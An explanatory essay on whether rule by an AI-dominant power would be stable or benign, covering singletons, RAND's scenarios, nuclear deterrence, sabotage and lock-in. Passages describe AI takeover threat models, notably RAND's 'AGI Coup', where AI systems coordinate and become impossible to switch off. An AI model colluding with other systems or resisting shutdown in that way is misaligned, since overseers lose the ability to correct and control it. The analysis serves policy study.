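# Rule by a dominant AI power: whether it would be stable or benign, and what Chinese dominance would mean for states out of favour

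## What dominance, stability and benign rule mean here

Artificial intelligence might one day let a single actor impose its will on the rest of the world. That actor could be a state, a few people who control a state's or company's AI, or an AI system that no longer takes instructions from anyone. Philosophers, forecasters and defence analysts disagree about whether such dominance is possible, whether it would last and whether people could live well under it. Much of the recent argument concerns the United States and China, and it matters in practice to every country that depends on either or has quarrelled with either.

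In an imaginary case, a country of thirty million people has a modern army, a decent economy and an old dispute with a much larger neighbour over a group of islands. Over one winter, its intelligence service concludes that the neighbour's AI can enter any government network, that the neighbour's automated factories can make drones faster than the country's allies could buy them, and that the neighbour can probably track the submarines the country relies on for deterrence. No shots have been fired when the neighbour's ambassador asks for a meeting about the islands.

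Sources disagree about how likely such a winter is. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, a forum post on how AI might reorder military power, makes the strongest claim, that the technological gap could grow until one nation can disable the armed forces of others, including their nuclear arsenals, with little retaliation. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington defence think tank CNAS, is more cautious and holds that a state would still have to turn its AI into wealth, power and influence, which may not always work. If the intelligence service is right, though, the ministers need to know who they are really dealing with, what they can still refuse, and how long the arrangement will last.

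### What a subject state can still refuse

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans. Definitions vary, which affects when AGI would count as having arrived. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025), a study from the American research organisation RAND, requires that a system can perform any intellectual task a human can, while CNAS requires only human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human or human organisation in nearly every field.

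Neither term covers who obeys whom. For that, writers on the subject use "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough superiority for one actor to get its way against all others and keep that position. The EA Forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that the advantage is relative to its time, since a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might be useless for that purpose now. It also warns that domination may be much harder to achieve than the ability to destroy. North Korea can threaten cities with nuclear weapons but governs nobody outside its borders. The neighbour in the imaginary case may not have a decisive strategic advantage either, because beating one country of thirty million is much easier than beating everyone.

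If an actor did achieve dominance, the result could be what the philosopher Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, called a singleton: a world order with a single highest decision-maker. This decision-maker can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and has effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, or even a moral code that spread everywhere and enforced itself. Any of these could solve problems of global coordination, such as arms races, that many independent states may be unable to solve.

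Bostrom thinks life originating on Earth will more likely than not end up in a singleton. His main evidence is the long historical trend from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms and city-states to nations and international bodies. This is weak evidence for a forecast, because the trend towards larger units has reversed within living memory. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 now, largely because empires broke up. Bostrom also acknowledges that some technologies, such as cryptography, might make a centralised singleton harder to build.

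Hegemony and empire lie between ordinary diplomacy and a singleton, and people constantly confuse the two. Ben Denison, a political scientist, complains in War on the Rocks' *Empire of Confusion* that writers now use "empire" for any unequal relationship between countries that they dislike. He prefers the scholar Michael Doyle's definition of empire as a relationship in which one political entity controls both the internal and the external policy of another. Yamamoto, in *帝国システムの国際政治理論*, a Japanese essay on imperial systems in international politics, defines a hegemon as a state with overwhelming influence over only the foreign policies of other states.

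To apply this test, suppose the ambassador makes five demands: cede the islands, send home an ally's troops, adopt the neighbour's technical standards, close a hostile newspaper and replace the prime minister.

Under hegemony, one state leads and sets the main rules, while the others keep their own governments and some power to refuse. A weaker country may have to give in to demands about troops and standards, or suffer heavily for refusing, but it keeps its newspapers and its prime minister.

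Under empire, a subject state cannot refuse any of the five outright, but it can delay. Nexon and Wright, in *What's at Stake in the American Empire Debate*, describe empires as ruling through intermediaries, with a separate bargain for each subject territory. Those intermediaries have interests of their own. There may also be a rival power to defect to.

A singleton removes that last option, because no state could successfully refuse it on any matter it thinks important. It may not care about the newspaper and may never make a demand about it. Bostrom imagines a machine that enforces a few background conditions and is otherwise almost undetectable in daily life. Such a machine would still fail the test, which is whether a state could refuse if a demand came. Republican political philosophers call this domination, which means being subject to another's power to interfere at will, whether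 or not anyone uses that power.

These categories overlap in practice. Some scholars count hegemony as a loose form of empire, and one country can be a hegemon to its allies while dominating a neighbour more harshly. Rule is imposed when its subjects did not consent to it and cannot remove it, so a world republic that everyone had voted for would be a singleton but would not be imposed.

### Who would be ruling

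The ambassador might speak for a government that controls its AI or, without quite saying so, for a small group inside that government or a company. He might also be reading out an AI system's decisions, which no human can overrule. Even if the demands were identical in each case, the prospects for the country receiving them would differ a great deal.

Pavel and colleagues describe dominance by a government in a scenario they call The New '90s. American companies build AGI in close partnership with Washington, which takes direct control of the technology and decides who else gets access. Foreign rivals trail by more than a year in building such systems and by several years in using them. How long this dominance lasts depends on ordinary factors such as export controls, security against theft and whether the public still regards the government as legitimate. Whether it is benign depends on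 who holds office. An elected government can drop a generous policy after the next vote as easily as a cruel one, so it is hard for a foreign country to get a credible commitment from it. A credible commitment is a promise that others have reason to believe because breaking it would be impossible or would harm whoever made it.

Imperial Rome is a useful comparison for rule by a small group. Lachmann, in *Hegemons, empires, and their elites*, describes emperors with almost unlimited formal power, who could confiscate a rich man's estate or have him killed. But each emperor still had to keep most of the aristocracy at least quiet, enrich his loyalists at court and pay for a dole to pacify citizens who had lost their land. Subjects received these benefits because the emperor needed their support or acquiescence. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* suggests that, once enough work is automated,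 a very small number of people might be able to gain a decisive strategic advantage. A clique whose soldiers, clerks and engineers were all machines would have much less reason to pay for a dole. It would also have fewer subordinates who could desert it, so the automation that made its rule more secure could also make it worse to live under.

An AI that answers to nobody raises different problems. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 and did not use them to take over the world. According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, Bostrom argues that many of the restraints on humans in such a position would not apply to an artificial system. For example, people are reluctant to stake everything they own on an even chance of doubling it. A machine that valued gains in strict proportion to their size would take the bet as soon as the odds were slightly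 better than even.

In The AGI Coup, another of RAND's scenarios, AI systems coordinate with one another and become so essential to society that even people who notice them misbehaving cannot switch them off. Their rule would be stable because society could not function without them, and their treatment of humans would depend on the goals they picked up in training. Pavel and colleagues admit that they cannot say how such a coup would happen, but they point out that one may not be necessary, since people might gradually hand authority to AI systems because the systems are more efficient. The government would still formally exist, and it would be difficult to say when it had stopped ruling.

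### Three meanings of "stable"

Stability can mean freedom from war. LessWrong's *Singleton*, a short wiki entry, credits a singleton with "strong stability" and says it would end arms races. Stability can also mean that nobody overthrows the ruler. Bostrom writes that a singleton might be perpetually stable in this sense, because surveillance, mind control and other security technologies could let it stop internal challengers from ever emerging. Finally, stability can mean that a ruler's aims stay constant.

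Peace, secure power and constant aims don't always occur together. The Soviet-led order in Eastern Europe was fairly peaceful but not secure. Its members didn't fight one another for four decades, apart from the invasions of Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968, but it collapsed within months. The Chinese Communist Party has held power securely since 1949, yet it has gone from collectivising farms to courting private investors. A foreign government that had planned in 1960 on the Party's aims being permanent would have been wrong, even though the Party stayed in power.

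The third sense, lock-in, may matter most to a country under foreign rule. It means that certain values or institutions become very likely to persist for a very long time. If those values are bad, the more secure the rule is, the worse off its subjects are. Bostrom lists what normally limits the damage when a single state goes wrong: competitors overtake it, other states intervene, its people emigrate, foreign inventions reach it, and a more successful society nearby gives reformers an example to cite. None of these would operate inside a bad singleton. "All the eggs are in one basket," he writes, though he adds that a good singleton might deliberately keep different societies going within it as a hedge.

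*Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* counts even the destruction or disempowerment of humanity as one of three kinds of stable outcome from the arrival of advanced AI.

### Three meanings of "benign"

Calling a ruler benign can mean that it has good intentions, that its rule has good effects, or that it leaves its subjects free, and many rulers have met only some of these standards. In the 1970s Julius Nyerere's government in Tanzania moved millions of rural people into planned villages with good intentions, hoping to provide schools, clinics and clean water. But many did not want to go, and food production fell, though drought contributed. Under British rule, Hong Kong became rich and its courts were respected, but London appointed the governor and residents could not remove him. Someone who judges rule only by its effects might call this benign, but someone who thinks benign rule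 must be compatible with freedom would not, however well the governor behaved.

Scholars of international relations often sort leading states into benevolent and coercive ones. In *Beyond Benevolence and Coerciveness*, Lanoszka finds this unsatisfactory because a powerful state can coerce others even when they largely consent to its lead, and either label plays down one or the other. Lanoszka instead uses republican theory to examine status, rights and how much choice the weaker party has.

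A dominant power's rule can be benign for most states and harmful to others. It could bring cheap medicine and a century of peace to most of the world, and the power could still take islands from a neighbour. A state out of favour is one whose territory, alliances, policies or political system the dominant power objects to. Which states are out of favour therefore depends on which power is dominant. Cuba, for example, is out of favour in Washington today but not in Beijing. A state's standing can also change with an election or a treaty. Average outcomes across all states reveal little about the prospects of a state out of favour, because it is an exception.

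### One outcome among several

All this assumes that one actor becomes dominant. Pavel and colleagues developed scenarios from a literature review and interviews with 26 AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers, and one actor becomes dominant in half of them.

| | United States gains | US adversaries gain | Both lose power | AGI development is halted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several actors in a race | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Cold War 2 | The Wild Frontier | The Corked Bottle |
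| One actor in the lead | The New '90s | Authoritarian Advantage | The AGI Coup | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

The even split results from the grid's design and does not indicate likelihood. The researchers chose scenarios based on the size of their impact, and they say these are neither predictions nor a complete set.

Cold War 2 is listed in the column where adversaries gain, but it describes rough parity. China has caught up, the United States has lost its clear edge, and neither commands the other. In Authoritarian Advantage, China leads and spreads its influence through Latin America, Africa and the Middle East with surveillance technology, infrastructure and shared computing power, while the United States turns inward. By the test of refusal, this is hegemony at most, because the scenario doesn't describe Beijing appointing foreign governments or dictating their laws. The New '90s is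 much the same, with Washington in the lead. Of the eight scenarios, only The AGI Coup comes close to a singleton, and no state runs it.

Pavel and colleagues also mention, but do not treat separately, an outcome in which the United States and its adversaries both gain in proportion at the expense of everyone else. This is a minor variant from RAND's American perspective, but a middle power, meaning a state with real economic or military weight that cannot compete alone at the frontier of AI, might consider it a separate outcome. Canada is such a state. *AI National Security Scenarios*, which came out of a 2025 exercise by Canada's Privy Council Office and the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank, lists global tyranny among several dangers, including relative decline through slow adoption of AI and war between the AI superpowers.

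Few people have put numbers on these outcomes. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* gives a two-in-three chance that the leading project tries for control by one nation, and a one-in-four chance that such an attempt avoids existential catastrophe, which makes about 17 per cent. It gives a one-in-three chance that the project tries for a balance among several nations, and a three-in-four chance that this avoids catastrophe, which makes 25 per cent. The remaining 58 per cent is catastrophe, in this account mostly AI taking over while nations compete or fail to coordinate. These are one person's guesses, with no data behind them. The total for dominance by one power also depends heavily on which rulers count. A world run by a single AI that had disempowered humanity would fall within the 58 per cent, and counting it as dominance would raise the total well above 17 per cent.

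## Whether a lead in AI could become control over other states

The neighbour in the imaginary case already had overwhelming power when its ambassador asked for a meeting. No country has that kind of power over all the others today. The United States has somewhat better AI models than China, and for a lead like that to turn into control over other states, five things would have to be true:

1. A small lead grows into a large one, because AI systems take over the work of AI research.
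2. The large lead brings much greater military or economic power.
3. That power overcomes nuclear deterrence.
4. Rivals fail to copy, steal, sabotage or attack the leader's AI in time.
5. The leader uses its advantage.

If each of the five premises had a 70 per cent chance of being true and they were independent, the conclusion would have only about a 17 per cent chance. But nearly all of them depend on how fast AI progresses, which is also the source of much of the disagreement about AI dominance. Very fast progress would make most of the premises more likely together, because rivals would have less time to hide their missiles or steal the leader's models. Slow progress would make nearly all of them less likely.

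### A lead of months

Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of about seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported a gap of four to eight months between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones, which anyone can download. The second estimate doesn't compare countries, but many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so it roughly agrees with the first. Both estimates are old by the standards of the field. They also exclude unreleased models and don't account for how many copies of a model each country has the chips to run.

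Automated AI research could make a gap like this much more important. An AI system that can do an AI engineer's job can help build a better engineer, which can then do the same, and a company can run as many copies as its chips allow. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) suggest that the early stages of this loop are arguably visible already, because coding agents have become so important to AI engineering. They quote William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought, an Oxford research organisation, who think a century of technological progress in a decade "seems likely" if nobody agrees to slow AI down.

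If that is right and technology starts advancing ten times faster, a country seven months behind would be almost six years behind, measured at the old pace. Six years may not be enough to dominate another state. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose 2024 essay series Situational Awareness makes the best-known case for AI dominance, draws a comparison with the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the American-led coalition destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war, losing 31 tanks while Iraq lost 3,000 or more. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology. At ten times the normal pace, building a lead that large would require a head start of two to three years. Seven months would be enough only if progress sped up by a factor of roughly 35 to 50.

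Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of even months could be decisive if AI improves fast enough, because the leader could have systems far more capable than humans while its rivals' systems were only about as capable as humans. His critics doubt that improvement would be so abrupt. The philosopher David Thorstad, whom Rendall and colleagues cite as one of the strongest sceptics, argues that good ideas get harder to find as a field advances. AI research also needs experiments, and a million automated researchers would have to share the same chips to run them.

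Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that advantage is relative. If AI improves armies gradually, other states can run their own projects and stay roughly level. They compare this with the Industrial Revolution, when technologies spread slowly through whole economies. Britain industrialised decades before Germany but still could not dictate to it in 1914. On this view, the first country to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage only if the jump in capability is extremely rapid or discontinuous.

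A lead of months means the United States will probably reach any given milestone before China, but that lead would make it dominant only if something irreversible happened before China reached the same milestone.

### Growing richer than everyone else

A lead in AI might become control over other states through economic power. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a country's economic power could come to depend on how many chips it has. (Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.) Rich countries with small populations have had trouble finding enough skilled workers. If AI agents can do skilled work, these countries can buy chips and run more agents, so a large population matters less.

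Aschenbrenner thinks growth rates in the tens of per cent a year are plausible once robots can do physical work too. At 30 per cent a year, an economy would be nearly 14 times as large after a decade. At 3 per cent, it would be about a third larger. But this gap assumes that the slower country never works out how to do the same thing. Suppose instead that two economies start out equal and both jump from 3 to 30 per cent, one of them a year later than the other. The leader ends up 26 per cent larger (1.30 ÷ 1.03) and stays 26 per cent larger for as long as both keep growing at that rate, an advantage too small for it to conquer the world.

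Tom Davidson, also of Forethought, argued in 2025 that one country could nevertheless outgrow the rest of the world combined without attacking anyone. This could happen if growth kept accelerating, with extra output funding more robots and AI research, which would then raise the growth rate again. A simple model shows how a fixed head start could then produce a widening lead in output, even if the follower never slowed down. Suppose the leader's output is proportional to 1/(*T* − *t*), where *t* is the current date and *T* is the date at which the formula would give infinite output, and a follower is on the same path one year behind. Four years before *T*, the leader's output is 25 per cent larger than the follower's. It is twice as large one year before *T* and about eleven times as large five weeks before.

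Real economies can't become infinite, so the formula has to fail at some point. Much depends on how large the leader gets before it runs short of energy, minerals or places to put factories. The follower would keep growing after the leader levelled off and might catch up, unless the leader had already taken resources that the follower needed. The United States would also start with only about a quarter of world output, so it would have to triple in size relative to all other countries combined just to match them.

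A state with a lead in AI would also have to build what its AI designs. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, stresses this problem in a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). Even if an AI had a brilliant idea for making drone swarms work, people would still have to set up the factories and production lines, and an army would then have to change how it trains and fights. Each stage involves thousands of small decisions by people who want different things and don't tell one another everything. Earlier technologies support his point. American factories, for example, took around four decades to reorganise enough to get large productivity gains from electricity. Very advanced AI might shorten this process a lot, since a fully automated factory has no staff who must be persuaded to change. But somebody has to build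 the first such factories, and existing companies, unions and planning officers would all have a say.

China may be better placed than the United States for this part of the contest. It accounts for nearly 30 per cent of the world's manufacturing and installs more than half of its new industrial robots. Aschenbrenner himself notes that over about a decade China added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. He expected power supply, more than chips, to limit the largest AI projects, and in 2024 he estimated that Huawei's main AI chip was only two to three times worse than Nvidia's equivalent in performance for the money. American export controls make it harder for China to get the best chips but don't reduce its lead in manufacturing. If dominance depends on making a billion drones, a country with slightly worse AI but far more industry could win.

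### Retaliation by nuclear states

Even a billion drones might not be enough against a country that could still destroy its attacker's cities. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a minuscule economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the result. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so a poor country that cares a great deal can outbid a rich one that cares less. If this remains true, a country with superior AI might get its way over minor matters but could not safely invade a nuclear state or depose its government.

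To compete in nuclear brinkmanship, a state needs a second-strike capability, meaning enough weapons to do terrible damage even after a surprise attack. An AI leader could try to eliminate this capability by destroying the weapons before launch, cutting off the people who give the launch orders, or shooting down the missiles in flight.

Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could probably defeat a nuclear deterrent. Better sensors would find even the quietest submarines, mouse-sized drones would sneak up on missile launchers and sabotage them, and robot factories would make thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. Hendrycks and colleagues think a state might achieve a "strategic monopoly", in which its rivals' nuclear weapons no longer protect them. Or it might achieve only "subnuclear dominance", in which it could, for example, wreck a rival's power grid and water supply with a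 cyberweapon while the rival's nuclear weapons still worked. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, warns that a successful first strike could begin and end a great-power war within hours.

Cold War history gives some support to these worries. Between the 1960s and the 1980s the US Navy was at times good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, discussed this history on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2026. They don't think such tracking would help an attacker much, because tracking even most of the submarines isn't enough.

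Nuclear submarines are hard to find because the oceans cover well over a hundred million square miles, seawater blocks radar, and the submarines are so quiet that they sometimes bump into each other. AI could help find them by combining faint clues from sonar, magnetic detectors and satellites, but the defender could respond by playing recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers. On land, Russia and China keep some missiles on large trucks, which can hide under bridges or netting, and the owner can build decoys or drive the trucks faster. Most of these tricks are cheap and need no advanced AI. The attacker has to find nearly all the submarines and missiles at the same moment, without being able to rehearse.

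Defending a large country against long-range missiles is also much harder than stopping short-range rockets over a small one such as Israel. An American system that might stop North Korea's long-range missiles, though not Russia's, could cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years, according to Winter-Levy. Even a perfect missile defence would leave other ways of delivering a bomb. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, and Fearon asks why a state couldn't smuggle in small nuclear devices the way gangs smuggle drugs.

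Cyberattacks on command networks are the hardest threat to assess. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* allows that superintelligence could produce a "wonder weapon" able to override cyber defences and disable command systems. But nuclear states have prepared for a similar problem, the loss of their leadership in an attack. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister for the captain to open if Britain appears to have been destroyed, and it may contain an order to retaliate. The Soviet Union had a system known as Dead Hand, designed to launch a response if the leadership was wiped out.

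The arithmetic of retaliation is unforgiving. Take a country with 600 warheads and suppose, purely for illustration, that 5 per cent of them survive a first strike and that 10 per cent of the survivors get through missile defences:

600 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 3

If an attacker destroyed 95 per cent of an arsenal of 600 nuclear warheads and intercepted 90 per cent of the rest, three would still be expected to arrive. To reduce that expected number to 0.1, only 1 in 6,000 warheads could survive the first strike and get through the defences. If the defences still let through 10 per cent, only one of the 600 could survive the first strike on average. Even then, the chance of at least one arriving would be about 9.5 per cent, assuming each warhead's fate was independent of the others.

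Warheads would not survive or be lost independently of one another, because many are carried on the same submarine. By Winter-Levy's estimate, one submarine could carry as many as 200. If a single submarine carrying that many escaped and a tenth of its warheads got through, 20 would arrive. Even if an attacker expected few warheads to arrive on average, that would be little reassurance if there were still a small chance of losing 20 cities.

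The figure of 600 is based on the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's estimate that China had at least that many warheads in January 2025 and was adding about 100 a year. The institute put Russia's military stockpile at about 4,300, America's at 3,700, France's at 290, Britain's at 225 and North Korea's at around 50. Many of these weapons are in storage, so fewer would be ready to fire. At the same illustrative rates, 21 or 22 Russian warheads would arrive but, on average, only a quarter of a North Korean one, so a small arsenal could stop protecting its owner long before a large one did.

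Experts also disagree about how much retaliation a leader would accept. Most academics who study deterrence think that destroying 90 per cent of Russia's or China's weapons would be of little use, because the remaining 10 per cent would still devastate the United States. American governments have long held that losing two cities is very different from losing 20, a view known as damage limitation. The academics would therefore expect the prospect of three arriving warheads to deter an attack, while a sufficiently frightened president who held the government's view might accept that loss.

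The case for deterrence is weakest if AI advances very suddenly. A state could make a breakthrough in analysing satellite images and intercepted signals that it already has, and its rivals might not know that their missiles had become easier to find. Filling an ocean with sensors, by contrast, would take years and everyone would notice. Lalwani accepts that a very fast takeoff could change the calculation. Fearon concedes that his argument would fail if AI could control minds, though he isn't sure that nuclear weapons would be among anyone's top five problems by then. Rendall and colleagues are less willing to rule things out, and report a comparison between humans speculating about how a superintelligence might disarm them and gorillas wondering how humans could defeat gorillas. The comparison is a fair warning against overconfidence, but it doesn't make a disarming strike likely, and a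 president would have to risk whole cities on a system that nobody had tested.

So an AI leader would probably struggle to subdue China, Russia or the United States. But only nine states have nuclear weapons, and the country of thirty million with the disputed islands isn't one of them. Fearon accepts that better AI could help a state take territory from a non-nuclear opponent, much as drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. Subnuclear dominance would be enough to subdue that country, unless a nuclear-armed ally was willing to risk its own cities to defend it.

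### Theft, sabotage and preventive war

Rivals would have a chance to act long before any of this. Aschenbrenner, the leading advocate of a decisive American lead, expected the United States to lose it through poor security. He thought American laboratories were so poorly protected in 2024 that China could easily steal the key algorithms. It could also steal a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. If the stolen system was an automated AI researcher, China could start its own intelligence explosion from the same point. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who also wrote a chapter for Perry World House, notes that a hacker reportedly broke into OpenAI in 2023 and that a Chinese national reportedly stole trade secrets from Google.

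Stolen weights are worth less than an equal programme, because the thief still needs enough chips to run them and the copy starts to go out of date immediately. A leader with very capable AI could also use it to secure its own networks. But a theft at the right time would erase a seven-month lead, and keeping a rival's spies out for years would be hard for any company.

A rival that couldn't steal a model might try to sabotage it. Hendrycks and colleagues believe that the great powers can already do this, and call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. In their account, each state spies on the others' AI projects. If one project looks like a bid for sole control of superintelligence, a rival sabotages it, starting with covert cyberattacks that spoil the training of new models. If these fail, the rival can damage the equipment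 or even bomb the data centres. Since every government can foresee this, none attempts such a bid. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to keep the standoff stable by spelling out how they would escalate, building data centres far from cities and letting rivals see what goes on inside them.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence is imperfect. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, but a data centre training a customer-service model may look exactly like one training a superintelligence, so a rival might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. Nuclear retaliation can also follow an attack, whereas sabotage has to come before an AI project succeeds and may only delay it. Rendall and colleagues say it is unclear whether cyberattacks would work. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* goes further, arguing that the first-mover advantage is so great that each side would be tempted to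 launch an unfinished and unsafe system first.

The remaining possibility is war, which Katzke and Futerman use to argue against an American race for superintelligence. Supporters of a race assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this. If so, China would have good reason to see an American project as a threat to its existence. It might launch a limited attack on data centres or chip factories, gambling that the United States wouldn't respond with nuclear weapons. The United States could avoid this danger only if China didn't understand what was at stake, if the project stayed secret, or if China thought it could win the race itself. The first contradicts the assumption that governments know about the military advantage, and the second is hard to believe because the project would need enormous data centres. In the third case,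 the United States would not have a comfortable lead.

It is a good argument, but according to IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, it requires the Chinese government to expect that, if the United States alone had superintelligence, either the Communist Party would lose power or China would stop being a great power. Rendall and colleagues give several reasons why a government might not act on such fears. Superintelligence doesn't exist yet, and officials may dismiss it as science fiction. An attack might not destroy the rival's programme. Citing a 2025 working paper on preventive attack by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND, they also find it hard to imagine a state starting a war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. The Cold War record is mixed, since Washington seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but never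 attacked.

Rendall and colleagues still think that a state might risk nuclear war, as the United States did over Cuba in 1962, if a rival's AI were clearly improving explosively. A crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, could escalate more easily if both sides also believed they were in an AI race. Brundage adds that the superpowers took a long time to develop the ideas, hotlines and habits that made the Cold War somewhat stable, and that AI could change the strategic situation within weeks or months.

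A government has little evidence to justify a preventive war before an intelligence explosion begins, and by the time the evidence is overwhelming, it may be too late for an attack to work. A government might therefore wait too long out of caution or attack needlessly out of fear. The possibility of preventive war makes dominance less certain without making anyone much safer.

### Using the advantage

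A government that kept its lead through all this would still have to decide to use it. The United States did not use its monopoly on atomic bombs in the 1940s to dominate its rivals. Winter-Levy attributes this restraint partly to leaders who believed the public would not tolerate an unprovoked nuclear strike and who didn't want to be seen as the aggressor. Lalwani imagines the US president being told that an AI system knows, with complete certainty, where all of China's nuclear weapons are. The president might not believe it, or might believe it and still not be sure enough to launch hundreds or thousands of warheads.

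A leading state might not have to launch a nuclear attack to control others. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib, writing for Lawfare, point out that if one country's AI disabled everyone else's nuclear weapons, that country could dictate terms to the rest of the world, for instance by demanding tribute on pain of annihilation. A threat does much less harm than a war, and a government that would never start a nuclear war might be quite willing to hint at one. It might also make threats out of fear. If it expected a rival to catch up within months, it might decide that this was its only chance to make itself permanently safe, and other states would find it hard to believe a promise not to use its advantage.

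Winning a war also doesn't guarantee control of the defeated country. The Gulf War coalition crushed Iraq's army but left Saddam Hussein in power for another twelve years. The United States had far better technology than its enemies in Vietnam and Afghanistan, but lost both wars after years of trying to impose governments that would survive without American troops. Those defeats had a lot to do with soldiers' deaths and the public's loss of patience. An occupier that could use machines as soldiers, police and informers would lose far fewer soldiers and strain public patience much less, so these defeats may be a poor guide to what an AI-equipped power could do.

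## Whether such rule would last

Suppose the neighbour has won. It holds the islands, its machines patrol the sea around them, and no other country can stop it from doing the same elsewhere. The losing country's ministers might decide to wait. Past empires have fallen or shrunk, and a people that can't win back its territory now can hope its grandchildren will.

Waiting for such rule to end might not work. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue that AGI would make it feasible to build an institution that pursues almost any chosen aims for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. They don't predict that anyone will build one. Their argument also requires the institution to start out with military and economic dominance that nobody can contest, which is a demanding condition.

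### What has ended regimes

Governments have fallen because foreigners intervened, rulers aged and died, technology or society changed, or their own people rebelled. Finnveden and colleagues don't claim that this list is complete, but they think AGI could remove all of these causes.

Foreign intervention ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years and the Aztec empire after about a century. Foreigners can also weaken a government just by living better. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Finnveden and colleagues cite, argues that members of the Soviet Communist Party lost faith in their system because people in freer countries were obviously richer and happier. As Bostrom noted, a singleton would face neither danger. But AGI alone doesn't create a singleton, and a power that had only taken some islands and frightened its rivals would still be surrounded by foreign countries.

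Caplan also thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. The Chinese Communist Party, for example, began turning towards private investors within three years of Mao's death in 1976. AGI might speed up medicine enough to stop leaders from ageing, or an AI system that never ages could rule directly. Yet an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing, presumably because most lose power in some other way first. A cure for ageing would greatly prolong a regime only if something else protected the ruler from rivals.

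Technology can change what people believe and who has power. Agriculture brought people into larger groups, which favoured hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. Finnveden and colleagues expect such disruption to stop once people have invented every major technology. Even before then, they think, a ruler with a large enough lead and unlimited loyal AI workers could absorb any new invention before a weak group could use it to overtake him. This assumes the ruler recognises which inventions are dangerous. Gutenberg printed indulgences for the Catholic Church decades before Luther's supporters printed attacks on them, and the Church still lost much of northern Europe.

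Rebellions usually need help from people who work for the regime. Romania's army changed sides on 22 December 1989, and Nicolae Ceaușescu was dead three days later. A ruler served only by machines would not face that danger, provided the machines obeyed. A crowd could still rise against such machines, but it would probably lose if they were numerous and well armed.

### Preserving a purpose

Finnveden and colleagues divide the problem of making such rule last into three steps: preserving the ruler's values as information, acting on them faithfully, and preventing anyone or anything from disrupting the institution that does so.

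Written constitutions preserve values rather badly, because they are only a few pages long and later judges have to guess what the founders meant. With AGI, a regime's founders could train an AI system to understand their aims in detail and store it to be consulted later. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* compares this to conjuring up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American constitution, and treating their views as decisive.

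Stored data can decay, but computers can correct errors by comparing copies. Suppose an institution asks three copies of a system the same question and follows the majority. If each copy is wrong 1 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, the chance of a wrong majority is:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

That is about one time in 3,400. With five copies it falls to about one in 100,000. The cost rises in proportion to the number of copies while the error rate falls exponentially, so an institution could make random errors as rare as it liked.

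Copies of one AI system, however, have the same training and blind spots. If a tenth of the errors come from a flaw that all three copies share, they are all wrong 0.1 per cent of the time, and the chance of a wrong majority rises to about 0.12 per cent. Even a thousand copies could not reduce it below 0.1 per cent. If every error comes from a shared flaw, a thousand copies are no better than one. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that their error-correction methods work only if errors are independent. They think this is a fair assumption for small hardware faults, and they propose storing copies in many places in case an earthquake or a meteor destroys a data centre. Neither error correction nor storing copies in many places helps with a mistake made in training.

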